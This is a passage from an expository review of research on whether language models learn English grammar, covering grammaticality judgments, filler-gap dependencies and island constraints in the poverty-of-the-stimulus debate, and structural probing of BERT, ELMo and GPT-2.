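Mahowald then used the prompt on a rare construction, "a beautiful five days", which breaks several regularities of English. The article "a" normally goes with a singular noun, and numbers normally come before adjectives, as in "five beautiful days". The construction also requires the adjective, since "a five days" is ungrammatical. A model that had learned only the common patterns should reject "a beautiful five days".

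GPT-3 and people both rated phrases like "a beautiful five days" as highly as the ordinary order, "five beautiful days". Both gave lower ratings to four faulty versions, such as those without the adjective or without the article. Both gave their lowest ratings to phrases like "a blue five pencils". Linguists explain this by saying that the adjective has to describe the group as a whole, while "blue" can only describe each pencil.

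GPT-3's ratings sometimes differed from people's. People found the four faulty versions about equally bad, while GPT-3 rated the version with a missing article higher than the one with a missing adjective. Linguists had claimed that "a beautiful mere five days" is better than "a mere beautiful five days". GPT-3 rated the second slightly higher, and people had no clear preference.

ChatGPT also did better under more careful questioning. Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, tested it on 2,355 sentences covering 148 contrasts from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. They used a version from the same month as the one that had scored 57.0% for Dentella and colleagues. In one experiment, they gave it a reference sentence and six practice sentences, opened a new session for every test sentence and repeated each question 50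 times. Across three kinds of task, ChatGPT agreed with linguists on about 89% of the contrasts. In an earlier study, ordinary speakers had agreed with linguists on 95%. Agreeing on a contrast is easier than judging every sentence correctly, because ChatGPT only had to rate the grammatical sentences higher on average.

### Models that analyse sentences

Later models can also explain why a sentence is grammatical or ambiguous. *Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2023, updated 2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, on the kind of exercise that linguistics students do. The researchers wrote every test sentence themselves to prevent the models from repeating analyses from their training data. Three graduate students in linguistics marked the answers.

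In one exercise, the models had to draw a diagram for each reading of an ambiguous sentence. "Eliza wanted her cast out", for example, can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or that she wanted a woman expelled. In another, they had to mark where a moved word had come from, such as "when" in "When do you think she will arrive?", which belongs with "arrive". In a third, they had to find the sound rule in 40 words of an invented language, such as a rule that doubles sounds like "f" and "s" between vowels.

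| Exercise (30 items each) | o1 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagrams of ambiguous sentences | 63% | 33% or less |
| Diagrams of phrases nested in phrases of the same type | 87% | about 36% |
| Diagrams showing where a word has moved from | 93% | 20% to 27% |
| Where a sound rule applies in an invented language | 63% | under 14% |

All four models did very well when they only had to say whether a sentence was ambiguous or contained nesting. These results are uninformative because every sentence in the first task was ambiguous and every sentence in the second was nested, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly.

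When o1 was asked to add another nested clause to "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented", it replaced "Nietzsche" with "that the philosopher Nietzsche admired". The new sentence is grammatical and has three clauses nested inside the main one, a structure that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text. Beguš and colleagues take o1's results as evidence against Katzir's claim that more time does not help a model.

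Critics remained unconvinced. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) reported that larger models do better but still do not understand language as well as people do. In December 2025, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues reported several failures by o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, at its highest effort setting in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*. The model accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which makes no sense on a second reading, and "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a verb. When the researchers asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it wrote a bizarre but grammatical one.

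People are prone to the first two errors too. Researchers study both sentence types because readers tend to accept them, and people did no better than chance on centre embedding in the 2023 study. The third error is better evidence that the model differs from people, since anyone can produce an ungrammatical sentence by shuffling words. Murphy and colleagues ran each prompt only three times and describe their report as preliminary. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these failures are evidence about o3-mini, not the models of late 2026.

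### What a correct verdict can show

A model that has read linguistics textbooks could judge a sentence correctly in several ways. It may have seen the sentence in a textbook, marked with the asterisk that linguists put in front of ungrammatical examples. It may apply a rule from a textbook, as a student does in a Latin exam. Or it may draw on the same knowledge that shapes the sentences it writes, and only then would its judgment be comparable to a native speaker's.

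Success on new sentences rules out simple memory, and success on invented languages rules it out even more firmly. But neither shows that a model is consulting its own grammar. A linguist can work out the rules of a language without speaking it, and o1 did something similar when it worked out invented sound rules. This is good evidence that o1 can analyze languages, but Beguš and colleagues leave open whether models can reason from their own knowledge of a language to describe its grammar.

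Mahowald's results offer a little evidence that GPT-3 has speaker-like knowledge. GPT-3 preferred the opposite order of "beautiful" and "mere" from the one preferred in the linguistics literature, so it was not repeating what linguists had written. In most of his other comparisons, though, the model's ratings matched both the literature and the human raters, so those comparisons cannot show where the ratings came from.

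Textbooks also complicate the question of innateness, because they label some sentences as ungrammatical, and nativists say children learn grammar without such negative evidence. Even if a model trained on textbooks judged every English sentence correctly, this would not show that anyone can learn those judgments from ordinary speech alone. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model only on the kind of language that children hear. But its answers about grammaticality would probably be useless, because adults do not ask toddlers whether sentences are grammatical, and the model would have had little chance to learn what the question means. Researchers would have to rely on the probabilities it assigns to sentences instead.

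## Questions, gaps and islands

Questions with words like "who" and "what" are a harder test of grammar than verb agreement, and the limits on how they can be formed were among the areas where models did worst on BLiMP. These questions are also the subject of the most direct disagreement in the debate over innateness. Two teams tested neural networks, including GPT-3, on them in almost the same way. One concluded that the argument from the poverty of the stimulus fails for these questions, and the other concluded that it probably holds.

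### Fillers, gaps and islands

In "I know what the lion devoured yesterday", the object of "devoured" is "what", which appears at the front of the clause instead of after the verb. Linguists call "what" the filler, the empty position after "devoured" the gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. The filler and the gap must occur together. "I know that the lion devoured yesterday" is ungrammatical because it has a gap but no filler, and "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday" is ungrammatical because it has a filler but no gap.

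A filler can be far from its gap, as in "I know who the footman believed the countess offended at the ball", and speakers can keep adding clauses like "the footman believed" until listeners lose track. But some phrases block the link. "I know what the actress bought the painting that depicted" is ungrammatical, although the intended meaning is clearly that the speaker knows what the painting she bought depicted. The gap is inside a relative clause attached to a noun, and a filler outside that phrase cannot link to it. The linguist John Robert Ross named such phrases islands in 1967, and English has about a dozen kinds.

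Two further constructions allow gaps that would otherwise be impossible, provided that the same filler has another gap elsewhere.

| Pattern | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Filler-gap dependency | I know what the lion devoured yesterday. | I know that the lion devoured yesterday. |
| Island | I know what the actress bought yesterday. | I know what the actress bought the painting that depicted yesterday. |
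| Parasitic gap | Which report did you shred after reading? | Which report did you phone Anna after reading? |
| Across-the-board movement | I know who John met recently and is going to hug soon. | I know who John met recently and is going to hug you soon. |

The phrase "after reading" is an island, so "Which report did you phone Anna after reading?" is bad. "Which report did you shred after reading?" is fine because it also has a gap after "shred". Linguists call the gap after "reading" parasitic because it depends on the other one. When phrases are joined by "and", a filler cannot link to a gap in only one of them, but it can link to a gap in each, which is called across-the-board movement.

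These patterns fit the nativist argument well. As Kobzeva, Arehalli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning filler-gap dependencies with neural language models*, children must learn that a dependency can be longer than any they have heard. Among about 100,000 sentences from transcribed conversations with children, only 44 had three layers of embedded clauses and 9 had four. Children must also learn not to extend dependencies into islands, although nobody tells them that this is forbidden. Yang and colleagues review experiments that found children are sensitive to some islands from about the age of three.

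Chomsky proposed in 1973 that islands result from a general limit on movement. A question word moves to the front in steps, and no step may cross more than one boundary of certain types, which in English are noun phrase and clause boundaries. "What" cannot move out of "the painting that depicted" because it would have to cross more than one of these boundaries in a single step. If this limit is innate, children do not have to learn that gaps inside islands are impossible, because they never consider them.

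In 2013, Pearl and Sprouse built a learner that works out island constraints from speech to children. For each gap, it records the chain of phrases that contain the gap, then multiplies the probabilities of all the runs of three phrases in the chain. Gaps inside islands get low scores because their chains include runs that hardly ever occur. However, Pearl and Sprouse gave the learner sentences already divided into phrases and programmed it to track these chains. A nativist can reply that these abilities are innate. A neural network that receives only words avoids this problem.

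### Four versions of each sentence

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, later published in *Linguistic Inquiry*, wrote each test sentence in four versions, with and without a filler and with and without a gap:

| | Filler | No filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | I know what the lion devoured this morning. | I know **that** the lion devoured this morning. (ungrammatical) |
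| No gap | I know what the lion devoured **the gazelle** this morning. (ungrammatical) | I know that the lion devoured the gazelle this morning. |

They then compared the two sentences in each row. In the first row, "this morning" directly after "devoured" reveals the gap, so its surprisal should be lower after "what" than after "that" (a negative difference). In the second row, "the gazelle" fills the place where a gap could be, so its surprisal should be higher after "what" (a positive difference). Each comparison measures the same words in both sentences, so their frequency cancels out.

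People respond in a similar way. In a 1986 experiment by Laurie Stowe, readers slowed down at "us" in "who Ruth will bring us home to", apparently because they had expected a gap there. But the second row is weaker evidence than the first, because the gap can still come after a filled object. "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle with" is a possible sentence, so a learner with perfect grammar could show little or no surprise at "the gazelle".

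Inside an island, both differences should shrink towards zero, because a filler outside the island doesn't affect what occurs within it. But the differences would also shrink if the network failed to retain information about earlier words in complicated sentences. To check this, Wilcox and colleagues tested whether information about gender could carry over into the same islands. In "The actress got mad after they insulted her performance", a network should give "her" a higher probability than "his" because of "actress", even though the pronoun is inside an island.

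### Wilcox, Futrell and Levy's results

They tested a 5-gram model and four neural networks. Two were LSTMs, one trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia (Gulordava and colleagues' English model) and the other on about a billion words of news. The remaining two were the transformers GPT-2 and GPT-3. They estimated that the Wikipedia LSTM was trained on about as much language as an eight-year-old has heard, and GPT-3 on about as much as 100 people hear in their lifetimes.

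All four neural networks learned the basic dependency, whether the gap was a subject, an object or the object of a preposition. They also learned that a filler can only link to a gap within its own clause. In "The fact that she knows who he surprised annoyed the jury", for example, "who" belongs to "surprised" and cannot fill a gap after "annoyed". The filler's effect shrank or reversed when the gap was in the wrong clause. In sentences with up to five layers of clauses, the effect weakened with depth but never disappeared, and GPT-3 did worst. The 5-gram model learned none of these patterns.

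They then tested seven kinds of island in each of the four networks. The filler's effect was significantly weaker inside the island in 24 of the 28 tests. GPT-3 and the news LSTM showed this for all seven islands, and GPT-2 and the Wikipedia LSTM for five each. Wherever they could test it, the networks carried gender information into the islands without loss, so the networks had not simply lost track of earlier words.

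Wilcox and colleagues concluded that the argument from the poverty of the stimulus fails for islands. The argument requires that no general learning procedure could find the island constraints, but these networks apparently found them, and they are general learners that engineers have also used for tasks such as handwriting recognition. Wilcox and colleagues added that this removes an argument for nativism but does not refute nativism itself. They expect the stronger arguments on both sides to come from comparing languages, as similar islands occur in unrelated ones.

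Their claim about amounts of text is less secure. They say that their smallest model, the only one of the four trained on anything like a child's amount of language, did as well as GPT-3, but it missed two of the seven islands.

Some of the island sentences also had a poorly matched control. "I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed" was compared with a sentence that had no embedded "after" clause. Wilcox and colleagues had themselves found that a filler's effect weakens with each extra clause, even in grammatical sentences, so some of the reduction could come from depth. The gender test does not rule this out, because models may retain information about gender better across embedded clauses. *Transformer Modeling of Syntactic Island Conditions across Training* (McInnerney, 2025) added the missing control by comparing islands with equally embedded clauses that are not islands,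 in models trained on different amounts of text. According to a later summary by Chang, Huang and colleagues, transformers showed some island effects in this study, but only after training on far more text than a child hears.

### One filler, two gaps

In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2024), also in *Linguistic Inquiry*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir accepted that networks could handle simple cases and tested parasitic gaps and across-the-board movement instead. They used networks as stand-ins for a general-purpose learner. If a network trained on a realistic amount of text comes close to the right pattern, the text probably contains enough evidence for it, and if the network fails, the text may contain too little.

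They used seven models:

- an LSTM and a transformer trained on 8.6 million words of speech from transcripts of conversations with children
- an LSTM and a transformer trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia
- GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J, an open model trained on about 400 billion words

Their "GPT-3" was text-davinci-003. They say OpenAI had not trained this version with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it had, so the scores also reflect human ratings.

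A program generated 8,064 sets of parasitic-gap sentences and 6,624 sets of across-the-board sentences from templates. A typical parasitic-gap sentence was "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon". Here "John's talking to" means John's act of talking to someone, which will annoy that same person. The ungrammatical version ends in "annoy you soon".

Their first criterion asks whether, after "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy", the model gives "soon" a higher probability than "you". Any difference in the right direction counts, however small, which is why they call it lenient. The second criterion also uses the sentences without a filler, and asks whether the filler makes the gap more likely than it would otherwise be. Some invented surprisals, in bits, show how the two can disagree:

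| Beginning of the sentence | "you" (no gap) | "soon" (gap) | No gap minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know who John's talking to is going to annoy … | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy … | 4 | 14 | −10 |

A model passes the first criterion if the difference after "who" is above zero. Here it is −2, so the model fails, because it rates the ungrammatical "you" as four times as likely as "soon". A model passes the second criterion if the difference after "who" is greater than the difference after "that". This model passes, because −2 is greater than −10. Changing "that" to "who" moved the difference 8 bits towards the gap, a factor of 256, but the model's preference for "annoy you" was so strong that "you" was still more likely than "soon".

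GPT-3 met the first criterion on 40.9% of the parasitic-gap sets and 71.6% of the across-the-board sets. The best scores among the other six models were 18.1% and 30.1%, so these models usually preferred the ungrammatical sentence.

The second criterion raised the scores of every model except the LSTM trained on speech to children. Lan and colleagues consider only the scores of GPT-3 and GPT-J "convincingly high". GPT-2 stayed below 80%, and the models trained on less text did much worse. The Wikipedia transformer scored 14.4% on parasitic gaps and 56.7% on across-the-board movement. Lan and colleagues concluded that networks approximate these constructions, if at all, only after training on far more language than any child could hear.

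### Adding the missing sentences

A failure could also mean that the network is a poor learner, which is why Warstadt and Bowman trust successes more than failures. To try to rule out poor learning, Lan and colleagues added 200 sentences, such as "I know who John's attitude towards upset yesterday", to the Wikipedia text and retrained the transformer from scratch. The added sentences were simpler than the test sentences, so the model could not pass by memorising them.

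| Test | Wikipedia only | With the extra sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, first criterion | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps, second criterion | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Across-the-board movement, first criterion | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board movement, second criterion | 56.7% | 97.2% |

They argue that the network's earlier failure was at least partly due to the text, because it could learn much more about these constructions once the text contained enough examples. If ordinary text contains too little evidence for a neutral learner, but people learn the constructions anyway, then people are not neutral learners. The researchers call this conclusion tentative because they trained only one network once, and a better learner might find evidence in ordinary text that this one missed.

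The experiment also partly supports the empiricist side. Spread over 90 million words, which Lan and colleagues equate with eight years of a child's experience, 200 sentences is about one every two weeks. A network with no built-in rule for these constructions improved greatly after that small addition, although it read the text several times. The argument therefore depends heavily on how many such sentences children hear, which they do not count. They also assume that children know these constructions within a few years, but offer no experiment on the age at which children do.

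Training on the extra sentences may also have taught something narrower than the grammar, since both they and the test sentences begin with "I know who John's" and end with a verb like "annoy" and an adverb like "soon". Lan and colleagues note a related weakness in the second criterion, which a model could pass by treating "who" as a sign that "soon" is likely and "you" unlikely anywhere in the sentence.

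The first criterion, despite its name, has the opposite fault of being too strict. It compares "you" with "soon", and "you" is a far more common word. Also, "you" is not always an error at that point in the sentence, because the filler could still have a gap later, as in the grammatical sentence "I know who John met recently and is going to introduce you to". Neither criterion cleanly measures whether a model knows the construction.

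### Better test sentences

Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, suspected that the parasitic-gap sentences themselves were confusing the models. "John's talking to" looks like "John is talking to", and the rest of the sentence makes no sense if it is read that way. Other sentences had complicated subjects such as "Bob's decision to dance with".

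The researchers tested GPT-2 on all 8,064 original sentence sets, on the 5,760 left after they removed the ambiguous kind, and on 10 new sets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the new sets to a detailed template, and the researchers checked them. A typical example was "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon".

| Sentences | First criterion | Second criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 8,064 sets | 5.6% | 68.8% |
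| Without ambiguous sentences, 5,760 sets | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| New, 10 sets | 60% | 80% |

Removing the ambiguous sentences barely helped, so "John's" was not the main problem. The large gain came with the new sentences, but they differed from the old ones in several ways. For example, the ungrammatical versions now had a name, as in "amuse Anna soon", while most of the original ones had "you" or "us". A name is much less common than "you", which could explain part of the jump from 5.6% to 60% without any change in how well GPT-2 handles parasitic gaps.

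Ten sets is also a very small sample. On the first criterion, GPT-2 was right about six of them, and its average preference was not statistically significant. The result on the second criterion was significant. Pistotti and colleagues present their findings as preliminary and say they do not overturn the wider argument. The findings do show that a score near 5% is weak evidence of what GPT-2 has learned, but they cannot show that a child's amount of text is enough, since GPT-2 trained on about 730 years' worth.

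### Training on 10 to 100 million words

Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested simpler constructions in models trained on the kind of language a child might hear. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on 10 million and on 100 million words, about 70% of it child-directed speech or other language suited to children. They also tested two stronger models of the same size from a competition for learning from little text. One was trained on concrete words before abstract ones, and the other on text converted into a stream of speech sounds.

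They used the same four-version design, with 20 sets of sentences for each construction. They mainly tested whether a filler had a significant effect and whether an island reduced it.

- *The 10-million-word model* did not learn the full dependency in any construction, although it learned parts of it. In some, for instance, a filler raised the surprisal of a filled object but did not lower the surprisal of a gap.
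- *The 100-million-word model* learned the dependency for objects, even when extra words separated filler and gap. It also learned that a clause beginning with "whether" is an island, at least when they measured surprisal over the whole clause. It did not learn that a clause beginning with "after" is one.
- *The two competition models* were better at giving ungrammatical sentences a higher surprisal than grammatical ones, but they mostly ignored islands on the main test.

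The ordinary GPT-2, with its billions of words, did much better but was still inconsistent on clauses beginning with "after".

These results are less favourable to the empiricist side than those of Wilcox and colleagues, whose Wikipedia LSTM learned both islands from 90 million words. The studies differ in the network's design, the kind of text and the number of test sentences, so the reason for the different results is unclear. With only 20 sets per construction, the tests could easily have missed a small effect, so a non-significant result does not prove that a model learned nothing.

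Chang and colleagues also tried enriching the text, with less success than Lan and colleagues. They added 100 sentences with clauses of the "after" type, and the models improved only slightly. They suggest that this points to a basic difference between networks and children, who may have innate biases to help them, but that does not follow from this experiment. The original texts already contained 4,145 and 20,115 such clauses, so 100 more barely changed the total. The added sentences also contained no fillers or gaps, so they could not show the models how a filler behaves near such a clause. Lan and colleagues had added examples of the construction they tested. Elsewhere, Chang and colleagues say more cautiously that their results leave the question of the poverty of the stimulus open.

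### Islands in Norwegian

Some islands in English are not islands in Norwegian, which makes the learning problem harder. English speakers reject "That was the book that I wondered whether he had read", but its Norwegian equivalent is fine. In both languages the subject of a sentence is an island, so speakers of both reject sentences like "What did the letter about create problems?" A child therefore has to learn which phrases are islands in their language. Nativists explain this by proposing that the limit on movement is innate but the types of boundary vary between languages.

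Norwegian is also a useful control for networks, because a network that always gave gaps in complicated phrases a low probability would appear to have learned the English islands but would make errors in Norwegian. In 2023, Kobzeva and her co-authors reported that networks could learn that some Norwegian clauses are not islands. Their longer 2025 study compared LSTMs and GPT-2-style transformers trained on about 113 million words of Norwegian Wikipedia and 90 million of English. The English text has about as many words as a child hears by the age of 8 to 13.

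The networks learned the basic dependency in both Norwegian and English, and they did well on the islands that the two languages share. They captured only some of the differences between the languages, and in one experiment they treated certain island violations as possible in English.

The networks' trouble with longer sentences depends partly on the word "that". Wilcox and colleagues tested nested clauses in sentences that left it out, such as "who the footman believed the countess offended". Kobzeva and colleagues tested sentences with and without it. Without "that", the filler's effect lasted through several layers of clauses, though it weakened more quickly in the transformers than in the LSTMs. With "that", the effect fell sharply at each layer. For people, "that" is optional in such sentences, and in a study of sentences with two layers, including it did not make them less acceptable.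 The networks seem to have learned a narrower rule than the one people know, tied to particular words.

Kobzeva and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not support the claim that a learner can acquire these dependencies without language-specific biases. This is a fair criticism of Wilcox and colleagues' conclusion, but it is not evidence that such biases exist. The networks may instead lack some general ability that children have.

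Researchers have interpreted *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024), by Howitt and colleagues, in different ways. Kobzeva and colleagues cite it among work that disputes the empiricist conclusion, because the networks' success depended on the type of dependency. Yang and colleagues list it among studies with largely positive results, because the networks captured various island effects. Both readings can be right, because a network may learn several separate patterns where a linguist sees one rule. An empiricist needs only those patterns to refute a claim about what can be learned from text, while a nativist wants to know whether the network found the rule.

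### Newer and larger models

Larger models handle these constructions better. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to rate sentences from 1 to 5. The test had 80 sets of sentences in English and Norwegian, including parasitic gaps like "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in?" GPT-4 gave the expected ratings for 100% of the English parasitic gaps and 83% of the English items with across-the-board movement, but only 29% of the Norwegian items with across-the-board movement.

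The English result is much better than GPT-3's 40.9%, but the two figures come from different tests. Johnsen asked for ratings instead of measuring probabilities, and he compared those ratings with the answers he expected, without collecting any from people. He also describes his expected answers inconsistently, marking "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" as ungrammatical in one place and well formed in another. In any case, these models have read far more than a child hears.

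People's judgments about islands come in degrees, and newer work tests whether models match them. People find "What did she go to the shop and buy?" much better than "What did she eat lunch and buy?", although both have a gap in only one of the phrases joined by "and". *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) compared human ratings of such sentences with the strength of the filler's effect in a range of transformers and found correlations between 0.54 and 0.80. A model that had learned only a blanket ban on gaps in joined phrases, or no restriction at all, would not show this pattern.

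Surprisal can show that a filler changes what a model predicts at a gap, but not whether the model represents the link between the two. To test that, researchers have to change the model's internal states and see whether its predictions change. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) does this with models trained on up to 100 million words.

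## Is there grammar in the model's internal states?

Behavioural tests often cannot show whether a model has identified the subject of a sentence or is matching the verb to the first noun. Researchers can investigate this more directly in a network than in a person, because they can record every number the network computes and change any of them. In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Millière divides the evidence into behavioural, probing and interventional studies. In a probing study, researchers try to read a grammatical property off the model's internal states. In an interventional study, they alter those states and check whether the model's predictions change.

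Nobody outside OpenAI can do either with GPT-3, because the company never released its weights, the parameter values learned in training. The evidence comes from models that anyone can download, including GPT-2, ELMo (an LSTM network from 2018) and BERT (a transformer from Google). Google trained BERT to fill in blanked-out words using the words on both sides, whereas GPT-3 predicts each word using only the words before it.

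### How a probe works

Each layer of a network represents every word as a vector, a list of numbers. In the large version of BERT, each vector has 1,024 numbers. After the first layers, a word's vector also reflects the words around it, so "bark" gets different vectors in "dogs bark" and "the bark of a tree". A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a linguistic property from these vectors, in four steps:

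1. **Collect labelled sentences.** Many studies use the Penn Treebank, which includes thousands of newspaper sentences with grammatical analyses.
2. **Record the vectors.** Researchers run the sentences through the language model and save each word's vector at a chosen layer. The language model itself does not change from here on.
3. **Train the probe.** Its input is a vector and its target is the label, such as "noun" for "dogs".
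4. **Test it on new sentences.** The score is the share of labels it gets right in sentences that were not in its training set.

A high score shows that the vectors contain enough information for the probe to work out the label. John Hewitt, who developed one of the best-known probes, points out in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that probing establishes only whether a model encodes something in a form that the particular probe can extract, not whether the model has learned it.

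### Sentence structure as distance

A probe for word classes predicts one label per word. Sentence structure is harder to test because it is a network of links between words. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) solved this by representing the structure as distances between words.

They used dependency trees, in which every word except the main verb links to the word it depends on. In "Dogs that chase cats bark", "dogs" links to "bark", "chase" links to "dogs", and "that" and "cats" both link to "chase". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path from one to the other.

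| | dogs | that | chase | cats | bark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dogs** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **that** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **chase** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **cats** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **bark** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

"Dogs" and "bark" are four words apart in the sentence but one step apart in the tree, while "cats" and "bark" are neighbours in the sentence but three steps apart in the tree. The tree's four links are exactly the pairs one step apart, so the full set of distances is enough to rebuild it.

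The structural probe looks for these distances in the vectors. It multiplies each vector by a matrix B, which selects and combines some of the vector's numbers, and then measures the squared distance between the results. For words i and j with vectors h_i and h_j, this is:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

In other words, the probe subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the difference by B, squares each resulting number and adds up the squares. Training finds the B that minimises the mismatch between these values and the distances in the tree, d_T:

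min over B of Σ_ℓ (1/|s_ℓ|²) Σ_{i,j} |d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)²|

The inner sum covers every pair of words in sentence ℓ, and the outer sum covers every sentence. Dividing by the square of the sentence's length, |s_ℓ|², keeps long sentences from dominating the total just because they have more pairs. The same B has to work for all sentences.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones, and the example suggests why. "Dogs", "that" and "cats" are each one step from "chase" and two steps from one another. With ordinary distances, two points that are 1 away from "chase" and 2 away from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, and three points cannot all be opposite one another. Squared distances avoid this problem if each link has its own perpendicular direction. With "dogs" at (0,0,0,0), "bark" at (1,0,0,0), "chase" at (0,1,0,0), "that" at (0,1,1,0)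 and "cats" at (0,1,0,1), every squared distance matches the table. For example, "cats" and "bark" differ by 1 in three positions, so their squared distance is 3.

Hewitt and Manning scored the probe by connecting the words of each test sentence with the set of links that had the smallest total predicted distance, then counting how many of the true links this recovered.

| Source of the tree | Links recovered |
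|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, without a probe | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors before they reflect any context | 26.8% |
| The same word vectors passed through an untrained network | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained network is the most useful baseline. It has the same kind of layer as ELMo but random parameters, so it has learned nothing about how English words combine. It still mixes information from neighbouring words, which lets the probe recover 59.8% of the links. ELMo's training therefore accounts for only about 17 points of its 77.0% score, and a reader who saw that score alone would greatly overestimate what ELMo had learned.

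A similar probe for each word's depth in the tree identified the sentence's main word 90.1% of the time with BERT large and 64.4% with the untrained network. The structure also took up little of the vectors, since allowing B to produce more than 64 or 128 numbers per word did not improve the score.

### Whether the probe learned the grammar itself

The labels used to train a probe contain grammatical information, so a powerful probe might learn the grammar from the labels and use the vectors only to tell which word is which. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random class, so "dogs" might always be class 17 and "bark" always class 4. The vectors cannot contain these invented classes, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them word by word. Their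 measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested three kinds of probe on word classes, using ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real classes | Random classes | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (a weighted sum of the vector's numbers) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

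The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real classes, but the large neural probe memorises random classes nearly as well. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore poor evidence about ELMo. In the task of finding the word that each word depends on, a neural probe was more accurate on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer because they could identify individual words more easily there.

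Hewitt and Liang's solution was to choose probes that score high on selectivity, which leaves the researcher to search for good settings. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice has the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without any help. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They repeat this with more and more labels. The total is:

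L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | vectors in block i + 1)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the labels sent so far gives to the next block. The second part of the formula is the total surprisal of the labels. If the vectors have a clear structure, a probe learns it from few examples and the total stays low. If the probe has to memorise the labels, surprisal is high in the early blocks.

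For word classes on ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's neural probe was 97.5% accurate on real classes and 91.9% accurate on random ones. The gap was much wider in the number of bits needed to encode the labels, at 96 kilobits for the real classes and 515 for the random ones. On ELMo's basic word vectors, before any context, the real classes also took fewer bits (173 kilobits against 302), although the probe was less accurate on them (93.7%) than on the random classes (96.3%). Accuracy alone would suggest that these vectors contain nothing about word classes. Voita and Titov also found that the number of bits, unlike accuracy, hardly depended on how they set up the probe.

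### Grammar without meaning

A selective probe could still be picking up meaning. In "dogs that chase cats bark", a probe that linked words whose meanings go together would connect "bark" to "dogs", because dogs bark and cats do not. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They trained probes on ordinary sentences, then replaced many of the words in the test sentences with invented ones, such as a made-up plural noun for a real one. Each sentence kept its structure, so a probe that had found only grammar should have done equally well.

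All the probes did worse. One of them, trained to recover the links directly, scored an average of 15.4 percentage points lower across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. BERT still beat a baseline of word vectors without context by 20.4 points. The structural probe was scored by how well predicted and true distances correlated. On that measure, BERT's lead over a baseline that used only the sentence's length and the most common tree for that length shrank by about half, from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 that results from linking each word to the next.

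These results show that the probes partly relied on meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell stress that this does not show the models lack grammar, because a probe trained on ordinary sentences may have learned to use meaning even where grammatical information was available. They recommend training probes on nonsense sentences as well, but did not have enough invented words to do so.

They also object that the trees in these tests are too simple. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees when the links have no direction or label, and some are much more common than others, so a guess is often right. With directions and labels, there are more than a billion. Links without labels also cannot distinguish "dogs chase cats" from "cats chase dogs", since "chase" is linked to the same two nouns in both.

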